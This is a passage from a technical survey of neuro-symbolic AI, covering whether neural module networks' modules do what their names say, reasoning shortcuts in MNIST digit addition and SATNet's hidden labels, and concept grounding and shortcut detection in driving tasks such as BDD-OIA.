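Lower scores are better. If a report mentions three touchdowns and *find* gives each a probability of one third, the score is 3 × ln 3, or about 3.3. If it gives 98% to the longest and 1% to each of the others, the score is about 9.2. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the lowest possible score here is about 3.3. Scores for modules that should select different numbers of passages are therefore not directly comparable.

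The text network learned from DROP's answers and from correct programs for 4,000 questions. It scored 65.3 out of 100 on answers and 11.2 on faithfulness, where lower is better. Also supervising the modules that find numbers and dates, using labels from simple heuristics, improved faithfulness to 6.5 and raised the answer score slightly, to 65.7. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing then worsened faithfulness to 8.4, because *find* now had to pick out the longest touchdown itself. Modules are more likely to perform only their intended functions if the program has a separate module for each function.

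The researchers also tested a catch-all module, *extract-answer*, which picks an answer directly from the passage and leaves no intermediate reasoning steps to inspect. In networks trained without correct programs, adding it raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, since it could handle questions that no combination of the other modules could express. But faithfulness worsened from 6.9 to 9.5. Whenever the parser chose *extract-answer*, the more interpretable modules got no training, and the shared text encoder learned to do the reasoning internally.

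Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, improved the modules without labelling their correct outputs. They paired questions that share a step, such as "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?", and penalised the network if *find[field goal]* gave different results for the two. On the same kind of faithfulness score, where lower is better, their network improved from 46.3 to 13.0, and its answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5.

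Consistency alone did not make modules faithful, because a module can be consistently wrong. In a smaller experiment, Gupta and colleagues paired the original questions with added ones such as "What were the field goals?" When they added partners only for questions about the longest event and the number of events, the network could satisfy the penalty by selecting the longest event in both an original question and its partner. The faithfulness score, where lower is better, barely improved, from 110.4 to 99.2. When they also added partners for questions about the shortest event, that shortcut stopped working. The faithfulness score improved to 25.9, and the answer score on counting questions rose from 36.2 to 58.8.

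### Whether faithful modules generalise better

If *find* really finds things, it should also work in programs that were not in the network's training data. Evidence from text supports this. Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions that involve a maximum or "greater than", then tested it on questions that involve a minimum or "less than", with the correct programs supplied. Supervising the modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3, but it also gave the network extra information about numbers and dates, so better faithfulness may not explain the whole gain. Gupta and colleagues also saw gains on new kinds of program without labels for the modules' outputs, for instance from 29.5 to 47.2 on complex arithmetic.

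Subramanian and colleagues found no such benefit on images. They tested three networks on programs that were longer than those in training, used *filter* more often or combined modules in new ways. The least faithful network tended to generalise best. This may be because even the repaired modules often selected the wrong boxes, and the flexible counter, unlike the restricted one, could make up for these mistakes.

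*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) found on three image datasets that generalisation also depends strongly on how finely the network is divided, especially the part that first processes the image. Good performance on new questions is therefore weak evidence that the modules match their names.

### Better scores on artificial scenes

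Modules' behavior matched their names much more closely on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In *CLEVR-Ref+*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a module network to mark the objects that a phrase describes, such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere". The last module turns the network's internal features into a map of the selected objects. The researchers attached a copy of this module to every earlier step and compared the resulting maps with the correct objects, which they knew because a program had generated the scenes.

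The overlap stayed high at almost every step, and Liu and colleagues called this the first quantitative proof that neural modules behave as intended. The exception was *unique*, which should pass on the one object already selected. Overlap fell by an average of 0.66 after this module and recovered after the next one. The researchers suspect that the network uses *unique* to prepare for the next step. The final answer can therefore be right even when the program misdescribes one of the steps.

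This network had two advantages over the one for photographs. Each correct answer was a map of objects, which contains far more information than "true" or "false", and the scenes contained only a few shapes, colours, sizes and materials. But a network can still get steps wrong on simple scenes. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives a CLEVR example in which a network trained through a fixed program misjudged an object's size, but the answer was still right because the program happened to ignore that object.

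Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, restricted what their modules could pass to one another. Modules that locate objects output only an attention mask, which has one number for each position in the image. At first the masks had a recall of 0.86 but a precision of only 0.41, mostly because they included faint patches of background. Later modules could ignore these patches, so training did not remove them. The researchers then added a penalty for unnecessary attention and used a finer image grid. Recall rose to 0.99 and precision to 0.98, and the network's accuracy also rose, from 98.7% to 99.1%. The scoring of the masks was more lenient than for NLVR2, because it checked only whether the centre of the attended area fell on the right object.

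The same researchers then found a limit to these scores. They trained a network on scenes in which every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder was one of four other colours, then tested it with the two sets of colours swapped. The network's probability of identifying an object's shape correctly dropped from 0.90 to 0.22. In one image, the "cube" module's attention missed a cyan cube and fell partly on a brown cylinder. The module had learned something like "cube in a familiar colour", which a test on the original colours could not have revealed.

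### Whether a module's output causes the answer

The faithfulness score depends heavily on how it is calculated. Subramanian and colleagues recalculated it in three other ways, for example by pooling all the boxes before computing F1, or by penalising only boxes that missed the right object entirely. The most repaired network scored 0.38, 0.55 and 0.62, and the one with the flexible counter scored 0.11, 0.39 and 0.25. The repaired network scored higher every time, so the comparison between them is solid, but a single value such as 0.47 means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

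What the score measures also differs from faithfulness in the usual sense, which Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg describe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Agreement with human annotators shows that a module's output is correct, but not that the network used it. *Find* could select every dog perfectly while a flexible counter ignored the selection and counted the dogs from the image.

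Running the program closes this gap when the answer depends only on the module's output. With the counter that adds up probabilities, raising one box's probability from 0 to 1 increases the count by exactly 1, so the selected boxes determine the count. *Filter* has access to the image, but it multiplies its scores by the probabilities from *find*, so it cannot select a dog that *find* has given a probability of zero. The exact values of the probabilities could still leak some information.

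Extra inputs can let a system reach its answer in ways that its modules' names don't describe. In *Learning to Reason*, the *more* and *less* modules compare two attention maps without access to the image, while the *compare* module also receives image features and may rely on those. The original system of Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' answer with that of a second network, which read the question as plain text. This helped with details that the parser discarded, such as the difference between "what is flying?" and "what are flying?", and with reasonable guesses, such as that a bear is brown. On real photographs, the modules alone answered 42.7% of questions correctly, a network that read only the question got 48.8%, and the combined system got 54.8%. The combined system may therefore answer that a bear is brown with little contribution from the modules.

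The direct test is to change a module's output and see whether the answer changes as the program implies it should. Recent work applies this stricter standard to models without named modules. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they choose a physical action, such as a route for a car. It counts the reasoning as faithful in the strong sense only if the computation of the action causally depends on the written steps. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) divides questions into steps such as *select*, *relate* and *filter*, links each step to a region of the image, and then intervenes on the layers of ordinary vision-language models. It notes that the intermediate objects in *relate* steps do not determine the answer, so a region can be linked to a step without deciding the answer.

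No test has become standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

Many newer systems use programs that call ready-made vision models instead of trained modules, but designers still use module networks for special purposes. In *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks* (2025), each module represents a physical stage in chip manufacturing, and the paper bases its claim of greater interpretability on this match. To confirm the match, researchers would have to compare each module's output with measurements from its stage.

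### Whether people can spot failures

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) tested whether modules help people understand a network. They compared two versions of a module network with MAC, a network that also works in steps but has no distinct modules. One version had learned which modules to use for each question from expert examples, and the other had learned this from the answers alone. Participants saw which words and parts of the image the network attended to at each step.

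In one task, people rated how clearly they understood the steps, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In another, they judged whether the network had answered correctly, without seeing its answer. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Network | Clarity (1–4) | Failures judged correctly | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, with expert examples | 3.47 | 54.5% (± 6.9) | 96.5% |
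| Modules, without expert examples | 3.33 | 62.5% (± 6.7) | 93.0% |
| MAC, no modules | 2.46 | 56.5% (± 6.9) | 98.9% |

People found both module networks much clearer than MAC, but they were clearly better than chance at spotting failures only with the version trained without expert examples. Their score with that version was six percentage points higher than with MAC, too small a difference, given the margins of error, to show that modules helped. People scored lowest with the version they rated clearest, though the difference from MAC was again within the margin of error. How well people felt they understood a network was therefore a poor guide to whether they could tell when it was wrong.

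Hu and colleagues suspect that the network trained on expert examples learned to imitate the experts' choice of modules without solving the problem that way. If so, its steps would look sensible even when they had not led to the answer. Hu and colleagues did not compare the modules' outputs with annotations, so they could not test this explanation. Subramanian and colleagues made that comparison for their own networks but did not run tests with people, so their results don't show whether their repairs would make failures easier to spot.

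## Digit addition: why correct answers do not fix what the symbols mean

Subramanian and colleagues could tell that *find* was missing dogs because experts had drawn boxes around the dogs. Developers who train a neuro-symbolic model on labels alone can't check its concepts this way. Researchers used a deliberately simple task, adding two handwritten digits, to work out when labels are enough to teach a model the right concepts. The rule of addition is not in doubt, so a model that gives the right sums for the wrong reasons must be misreading the digits.

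### Learning to read digits from sums

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced the task in *DeepProbLog*, the paper that presented the programming language of that name. The input is two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the label is their sum. The program needs only two lines. One declares that a neural network will supply the relation *digit* by giving each image a probability for every number from 0 to 9. The other is the rule:

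    addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2.

Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the number N1, Y shows N2, and Z is N1 + N2. The same network reads both images. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, without labels for the individual digits.

As in the driving example, DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that give a particular label, here the pairs of digits with a particular sum. With x₁ and x₂ for the images:

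p(sum = s | x₁, x₂) = Σ p(a | x₁) × p(b | x₂), summed over all digits a and b with a + b = s

A longer paper on the system, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), applies the formula to images of a 0 and a 1. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for 0 and 0.1 for 1, and the second image 0.2 for 0 and 0.6 for 1. The two pairs that add up to 1 are 0 + 1, with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and 1 + 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the sum 1 has probability 0.50.

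Training adjusts the network to raise that number. A small increase in the probability that the first image is a 0 raises the total by 0.6 times as much, because the second image is a 1 with probability 0.6. The same increase in the probability that the first image is a 1 raises it by only 0.2 times as much. Training therefore strengthens the reading that the network already favours. Here that reading is correct, but if the network had started by reading the 0 as a 1 and the 1 as a 0, this example would have strengthened that mistake, since 1 + 0 is also 1.

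In practice the network learned to read digits well without any digit labels. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of sums right, against 93.5% for an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly. With 3,000 pairs the scores were 92.2% and 78.3%. The researchers then moved the trained digit network, without further training, into a program that adds two-digit numbers, and it got 93.4% of those sums right. A network that had confused some digits with others could not have done this, so the symbols had acquired their intended meanings.

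### Sixty readings of four digits

Success on the full task depends on which sums the training data contain. Marconato and colleagues show this by shrinking the data to two examples: a 4 and a 5 labelled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labelled 5. They point out that a network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

Many other readings work equally well. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, and the network can combine any of the ten with any of the six. That makes 60 readings, of which one is intended and 59 are reasoning shortcuts. A million more images of the same digits in the same pairs would still leave all 60, but new pairs reduce the number quickly:

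| Sums in the training data | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| These two and 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 |
| These two and 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| All four | 1 |

The sum 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5, because only one digit gives 10 when added to itself. The first sum then fixes 4. Adding the sum 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3, which in turn fixes 2.

Some researchers treat the task as a puzzle in which each training example is a clue. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) proves that a task is learnable if and only if its puzzle has exactly one solution. It also shows that the expected error grows with the disagreement among the solutions. In the third row of the table, all six solutions agree about 4 and 5, so a network that fits the data must read those digits correctly, but the data do not determine how it reads 2 and 3.

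*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the clues, and gives an addition example in which the digits 1 and 2 can be swapped without changing any sum. Checking for such swaps is not enough, because the three sums in the second row of the table allow none but still have six solutions. In one of these, the network reads every 2 and 5 as one too high and every 3 and 4 as one too low.

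### Counting the shortcuts

For the general case, Marconato and colleagues describe what a concept extractor has learned as a mapping, α. For each true combination of concepts g, the mapping gives the combination α(g) that the extractor outputs. With β for the rule that turns concepts into a label, a mapping fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

and the number of shortcuts is

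(number of mappings that the extractor can learn and that fit) − 1

The formula subtracts 1 to exclude the intended mapping, which leaves every combination unchanged. It comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), an early theoretical analysis of shortcuts. It covers shortcuts in which the extractor always maps a given combination to the same output.

The exclusive-or rule makes the shortcuts easy to count. Each input shows two digits, both either 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose first that the extractor looks at both digits together and can output any of the four combinations for each of the four inputs, which allows 4⁴ = 256 mappings. To get every label right, it has to read 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each as either 01 or 10. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 mappings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts.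 Twelve of the shortcuts give two different inputs the same reading, so nobody could recover the digits from the concepts even by renaming them.

If the extractor has to read each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. A model that has learned this shortcut predicts every label correctly while misreading every digit.

When the training data include every combination and the extractor is unrestricted, each label that M different combinations can produce multiplies the number of mappings that fit the data by M^M. For adding two digits, which has 100 possible pairs, this gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ shortcuts. There are no shortcuts if one network reads each image separately.

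The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the extractor. The exclusive-or example shows the effect of the extractor, and the table of sums shows the effect of the training data. Two rules for combining yes-or-no concepts A and B, each equal to 0 or 1, show the effect of the rules. The rule "2A + B" gives a different label for each of the four combinations, so it has no shortcuts. The rule "A or B" gives the same label for three of them, so an unrestricted extractor has 3³ − 1 = 26 shortcuts. This is the rule that made the car stop for a red light or a pedestrian.

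The training objective matters because developers can require more than correct labels. For example, they might require that a second network can redraw each image from its concepts. Of the 60 readings of the four digits, 24 give two different digits the same number. This requirement would exclude those 24, because the network cannot produce two different drawings from the same number. It would leave the correct reading and 35 shortcuts. Most methods for repairing wrongly grounded concepts change one of these four things.

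Switching to another neuro-symbolic design does not by itself change the number of shortcut mappings. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning all derive the same label from the same concepts when those concepts are predicted with certainty, so a mapping that is a shortcut for one is a shortcut for all three.

### What unlimited data can and cannot settle

Marconato and colleagues show that shortcuts can persist even with infinite data. If two combinations of concepts lead to the same label, a perfect extractor can be altered to output the second whenever the first is true without changing any labels. The altered extractor therefore fits any number of labelled images as well as the perfect one does. The network only has to be flexible enough to learn the alteration.

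Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, ask how wrong the concepts can become. They measure how much a rule reveals by D, the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. If there are C combinations in all, D is at most C − 1, which it reaches only when every label leaves just the true combination. They prove that if D is below this maximum and the extractor is unrestricted, some extractor has zero label loss but unlimited concept loss. For exclusive-or, C is 4 and D is 2, so the result applies.

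The theorem's unlimited concept loss is a worst case. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the extractor gives to the true combination, so it grows without limit only as p approaches zero, when the extractor is wrong and completely confident. The theorem shows that such an extractor exists, but not that training will find it. Yang and colleagues derive finite limits for extractors whose confidence is capped, but the cap can achieve this merely by preventing the extractor from ruling out the truth, so the concepts may still be wrong.

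Conversely, if the number of shortcuts is zero, then under certain assumptions any model that fits the labels perfectly has also learned the right concepts. One of these assumptions is needed because the formula counts only fixed mappings, while a real extractor can divide its probability between several combinations. In DeepProbLog, dividing probability between combinations with different labels worsens the fit to the training labels. For example, an extractor that gives 0 + 1 and 0 + 2 a probability of one half each also gives the sums 1 and 2 one half each, so the correct sum gets a probability of only one half. The Semantic Loss has the same property, but for designs based on degrees of truth it depends on how they define "and" and "or".

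### Why sums are enough for the full task

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, explain why DeepProbLog's network learned to read digits. They assume that the same network reads every image, that the images in an example are drawn independently, that the rule is known, and that some version of the network would get every label right. Under these assumptions, the network can learn the concepts from labels alone, given enough data, exactly when the rule gives a different label to each pair of identical digits (0 and 0, 1 and 1, and so on).

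Sums pass this test because adding each digit to itself, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, gives ten different results. Products also pass, but exclusive-or fails because the label is 0 for both 00 and 11.

Doubles matter because a common mistake will sometimes occur twice in the same example. Suppose that 5% of all images are 7s that the network reads as 1s. If the images are drawn independently, 0.25% of pairs will consist of two such images, and the network will answer 2 where the label is 14. No systematic misreading can stay hidden from the labels forever. For a rule that combines M images, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth prove that

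concept error ≤ constant × (label error)^(1/M)

as the label error approaches zero. With two images, the concept error may shrink only as fast as the square root of the label error, so a small label error can go with a considerably larger concept error. For sums they prove a stronger result, that the concept error shrinks at least in proportion to the label error, because misreading one digit always changes the sum if the network reads the others correctly. Products lack this advantage, since misreading the digit next to a 0 leaves the product at 0.

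### How far the assumptions hold

MNIST addition meets these conditions by design. Each image shows one legible digit, and the training data contain all kinds of digit pairs. The 2019 DeepProbLog paper also reports results on tasks that lack some of these features.

In one of these tasks, a single image showed two coins, and the label indicated whether they showed the same side or different sides, a form of exclusive-or. Two networks each received the whole image, and each was supposed to read one coin. The labels did not determine which network should read which coin or which side to call heads, so there were four equally good solutions. Of 100 training runs, 11 reached the intended solution, 33 reached one of the other three, and 56 reached none. The intended solution made up a quarter of the 44 successes, as expected by chance. When the researchers added ten examples that also gave the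 side of one coin, 92% of runs reached the intended solution.

In a simplified poker game, the network received images of four cards and learned from the chances of winning, losing or drawing. Although one example in ten also included the identity of a hidden fifth card, the network confused cards in 4 of 10 runs. Sometimes it swapped queens and aces, and sometimes it classified both queens and kings as kings.

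A third task replaced the written sum with another image, so that an example might show a 3, a 5 and an 8. The network quickly learned to read every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 is always correct. This is the only shortcut if the training data include every sum up to 9. To get all those sums right, the network must read each digit n as n times its reading of 1. Nine times that reading cannot exceed 9, so the network can read a 1 only as 1 or 0. The risk is therefore not necessarily low when only one shortcut exists, and the correct reading is guaranteed only when there are none. The researchers solved the problem by penalizing the network for giving all images the same reading, but this led consistently to the right digits only at the strongest of three settings.

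In a real application such as driving, the traffic light and the pedestrian appear in the same dashcam image, so a developer cannot simply give each to the network separately, as with MNIST digits. The counting formula also assumes that the image determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Marconato and colleagues consider this true of digit addition and the simplified driving task, but on a real road, a parked van may half hide a pedestrian, or a driver may stop for a reason that is not on the list of concepts.

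The count also becomes hard to compute. With k yes-or-no concepts there are 2ᵏ combinations and (2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ) possible mappings, or more than 16 million mappings for three concepts. Finally, the guarantees that rely on a zero count apply only to models that fit the labels perfectly, and more than half of the coin runs never came close to any solution.

Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, though they list many benchmark tasks on which ordinary training has produced them.

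### SATNet and its hidden labels

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) was an early warning about grounding, a problem it seemed to have solved. It is a neural-network layer that approximately solves logic problems by satisfying as many conditions as possible. It also learns the conditions from examples, so it can learn the rules of Sudoku from solved puzzles. In the most striking test, the puzzles' digits were MNIST images instead of typed numbers. An ordinary image network read the digits, the SATNet layer filled in the grid, and the two learned together from 9,000 puzzles. The system solved 63.2% of new puzzles completely.

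The developers described the learning as "minimally supervised", and the paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine-learning conference. The system's score was close to the maximum possible with a very good digit reader. Puzzles had 36.2 filled cells on average, so a network that reads 99.2% of digits correctly would read every digit in a puzzle correctly about 75% of the time. It was therefore reasonable to infer that the system had learned by itself which image stood for which number.

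Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found another explanation in the published code. During training, the program compared all 81 cells of its output with the solved puzzle, including the cells that were filled in at the start. This makes no difference for typed puzzles, because SATNet copies the starting numbers unchanged. With image puzzles, however, the output in each of those starting cells was the image network's reading of the digit, so the comparison in effect gave the network the correct label for each image. This came to roughly 326,000 digit labels over the whole training set.

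Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the comparison and trained the system ten times. Its accuracy stayed at 97.6% on typed puzzles but fell to 0% on images, even for the puzzles it had trained on, and the image network never read digits better than chance. Even with the hidden labels, the original version was less reliable than it had seemed. Eight of ten runs failed completely, and the average accuracy on new puzzles was 11.9%. In the two successful runs, the image network learned to recognise digits before the SATNet layer began to solve puzzles.

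This failure showed that people were wrong to take a high score on completed puzzles as evidence that the system had grounded its symbols unaided. It had received the meaning of each symbol through hidden labels during training. Without those labels its answers were wrong too, so the failure was not a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense.

A year later, *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) reported 64.8% without labels for the given cells. The method first sorted the images into nine groups by appearance, without information about which number each group stood for. Then, while the SATNet layer learned the rules, the method matched groups to numbers using the correct numbers for the cells the system had to fill in. Those numbers were essential because the rules of Sudoku do not distinguish one digit from another. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a solved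 grid leaves it valid. The method also depends on concepts that look different from one another. The sorting technique was already known to group MNIST digits with 95% accuracy, and few concepts in real scenes are so easy to tell apart by appearance.

### What survives a shortcut

A model with a reasoning shortcut can be as accurate as a correct one on examples like those in its training data, and it follows its rules just as strictly. Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are not a problem when users need only accuracy on such examples and compliance with the rules.

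A network can answer correctly while misreading the digits, which is a problem for anyone who relies on its concepts. The network that learned from two sums to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 correctly answers 9 when shown a 4 and a 5, but its log records "3 + 6 = 9". As with the car that reports a red light when it sees a pedestrian, the log is faithful but poorly grounded. A person can easily spot the mistake with digits, but when concepts are harder to check by eye, the correct answer would make the false explanation more convincing.

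The concepts also fail when someone uses them for another purpose. If the same network is reused in a program that adds two-digit numbers, it reads 45 + 32 as 36 + 14 and outputs 50 instead of 77. The misreading also affects formal verification, in which engineers prove that a model always has some property. They could prove that the answer is at least 5 whenever the model reads one of the digits as 5. The proof would be valid, but it would not cover images of a 5, which this network reads as 6.

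## Driving decisions: finding and repairing wrongly grounded concepts

Misreading a 4 as a 3 is harmless, so researchers also study reasoning shortcuts in BDD-OIA, a driving task where wrong concepts could be dangerous. A model takes a dashcam image and predicts which of four actions the car may take: go, stop, turn left or turn right. The full task has about 20 yes-or-no concepts, such as the colours of traffic lights and the presence of pedestrians. The driving example used so far is a simplified version, in which a model that confuses red lights with pedestrians still always predicts correctly whether the car should stop.

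### Twenty-seven ways to obey one rule

Leaving green lights aside, an image can show a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. The first three all require a stop, so the extractor can read each of them as any of the three, but it must read "neither" correctly. That makes 27 mappings that fit: the correct one and the 26 shortcuts already counted for the rule "A or B". Two of the wrong ones are easy to picture:

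| The camera shows | Intended reading | Merged reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | red light | red light | pedestrian |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| Both | both | red light | both |

If a pedestrian steps into the road where there is no red light, both wrong models stop the car and give a red light as the reason.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* describes what could happen if developers reused such concepts in a self-driving ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may ignore red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. If a person is in front of it, a model with the merged reading detects a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives at the person. With the swapped reading, the ambulance does the same and also stops at real red lights when the road is clear.

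Under the new rule, only 4 of the 27 mappings lead to the right decision every time. To protect pedestrians, the extractor must report a pedestrian in both of the situations that include one, and 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 mappings do this. The other 15 would send the ambulance at a pedestrian in at least one situation. These counts don't measure how likely training is to produce each mapping, but the original labels don't favor a safe one.

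Adding concepts greatly increases the number of mappings that fit. If we add green lights, which the stopping rule ignores, six combinations require a stop and two do not, so an unrestricted extractor has 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 mappings that fit. Errors can also spread to concepts that developers add later. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that already confuses pedestrians with red lights and, when it then learns to stop for stop signs, may count those as red lights too.

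### Proofs about the wrong thing

Suppose engineers want to prove that a car always stops when a pedestrian is on the road. They write this property as a formula, translate the car's network into logic and use an automated reasoning tool to check whether the property holds. But nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so the engineers take the definition from a trained concept extractor, which may come from another company.

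With the merged extractor, the concept "pedestrian" is never true, so the tool would have no cases to check. It would confirm both that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true and that the car drives on whenever "pedestrian" is true. Engineers could catch this by checking that the concept is sometimes true, but the swapped extractor would pass that check. With that extractor, they could prove that the ambulance never drives on when "pedestrian" is true, but the ambulance would still drive at real pedestrians.

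### How good the concepts are in practice

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a collection of tasks known to have shortcuts, for studying such errors systematically. The tasks include arithmetic with handwritten digits, logical patterns of coloured shapes, and driving. Most come with a program that generates new examples, so researchers can test a model on combinations of concepts it did not see in training. BDD-OIA consists of real images and has no such generator, so Bortolotti and colleagues added SDD-OIA, a version with computer-generated traffic scenes. From their tests with rsbench, they conclude that obtaining good concepts is "a far-from-solved problem".

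Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured concept quality on three of the tasks: MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a model learns from sums of two even digits or two odd digits, but never one of each. In Kand-Logic, it decides whether images of red, blue and yellow shapes follow the same pattern. The model can confuse colours with shapes because a match in either can be enough.

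Without any repair, DeepProbLog's concepts had an average F1 of 0.04 on MNIST-EvenOdd, 0.25 on Kand-Logic and 0.08 on BDD-OIA. On MNIST-EvenOdd it classified 8% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss did about as badly on the two artificial tasks, which is expected if the shortcuts come from the task rather than the model's design.

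F1 can show that concepts are bad, but not how they went wrong. A *confusion matrix* shows this by counting how often the model predicts each concept for each true concept. The swapped reading is obvious in this table, because images of pedestrians all fall in the "red light" column and images of red lights all fall in the "pedestrian" column. Filling in the table requires a set of test images in which people have labeled the true concepts.

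Bortolotti and colleagues also provide a summary of the confusion matrix called *concept collapse*:

collapse = 1 − (concept values that the model ever outputs ÷ all possible values)

The two-concept driving task has four possible concept combinations. The merged extractor outputs only "neither" and "red light", so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The swapped extractor outputs all four and scores 0, the same as a perfect extractor. A low collapse score therefore does not rule out a mapping that would make an ambulance drive at pedestrians.

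### Checking a task before training

Developers who have no concept labels can still estimate how many shortcuts a task has by using countrss, a program in the rsbench package. It represents each mapping from true concepts to predicted ones as a grid of zeros and ones, encodes the requirement that every label be correct as a logical formula, and estimates how many grids satisfy that formula. The grid that swaps red lights and pedestrians satisfies it, but a grid in which the model overlooks pedestrians does not, because the car would fail to stop for a pedestrian when there is no red light.

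To keep the formula manageably small, countrss has to assume that the extractor processes each part of an input separately. Developers can easily arrange this for two digits, but a driving network usually receives the whole scene, so it can learn mappings that countrss doesn't count. A low count is therefore less reassuring for driving scenes than for pairs of digits. The count also doesn't show whether a particular model has learned one of the shortcuts.

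*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* points out that countrss is also limited by having to list every combination of true concept values. Kand-Logic has 18 concepts with three values each, which gives about 387 million combinations. The paper instead offers a program that searches for a mapping other than the intended one that satisfies all the rules. If there is none, the program certifies that the task has no shortcuts.

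By default, this certificate covers only one-to-one mappings, in which no two things share a symbol. A small task called MNIST-Half, with the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, passes because the correct mapping is the only one-to-one mapping that fits. But a network could also get every sum right by reading the 2 as 3, the 3 as 2 and the 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, or by reading them as 4, 1 and 2. In the driving task, the same restriction would let the program find the swapped reading but not the merged one. Without the restriction, the program finds both shortcuts in MNIST-Half, so developers who want a meaningful certificate should run it that way.

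On BDD-OIA, the search reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts in about half a second. The researchers had given the program only a few invented examples, and a full training set might exclude many of these shortcuts. They then tried to repair the task by fixing the meaning of one symbol at a time until no shortcut remained. This took 21 steps, one for each symbol in the model, so the repair amounted to specifying what every symbol means. On SDD-OIA the procedure failed within its limit of 100 steps, which is puzzling because fixing all 21 symbols should leave only the intended mapping.

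### Comparing separately trained models

Developers can also train several models on the same labels and compare the concepts they learn. Under the assumptions of the identifiability theorem, all models that fit the labels perfectly must learn the same concepts if there are no shortcuts, so disagreement between such models is a warning that shortcuts exist. Agreement is much weaker evidence that there are none, since the models may all have learned the same shortcut.

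A 2024 method called BEARS makes disagreement more likely by rewarding a group of extractors, usually 5 to 10, for learning different readings. Suppose half of them classify a lone pedestrian as a pedestrian and the other half as a red light. Both readings lead to a certain prediction that the car must stop, so the average prediction is also certain, but the average gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. The user correctly sees that the labels support the decision to stop but not one particular reason for it.

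A single ordinary extractor cannot express this, because it predicts each concept independently. If it gave both concepts a probability of 0.5, it would give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to there being neither, and the probability of stopping would be only 0.75. Training on the label "stop" raises that probability, which can reach 1 only if the extractor becomes certain of at least one concept. This helps explain why, as Marconato and colleagues report, neuro-symbolic models tend to be very confident even about badly grounded concepts.

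Neuro-symbolic diffusion models use a single network to avoid the problem. They start with all concepts hidden and fill them in over several steps, so that one concept can depend on another. For example, once the model has ruled out a pedestrian, it can predict a red light. Marconato and colleagues write that these models match or improve on BEARS in how well their confidence reflects their accuracy and in how accurately they predict concepts on unfamiliar data. Some of these researchers helped develop the methods, so independent comparisons would be useful.

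Neither method corrects a concept by itself. They are useful because they show developers which concepts to pay people to label. In experiments with BEARS, choosing concepts this way took fewer labels than choosing them by an ordinary model's uncertainty.

### Looking at the intermediate outputs

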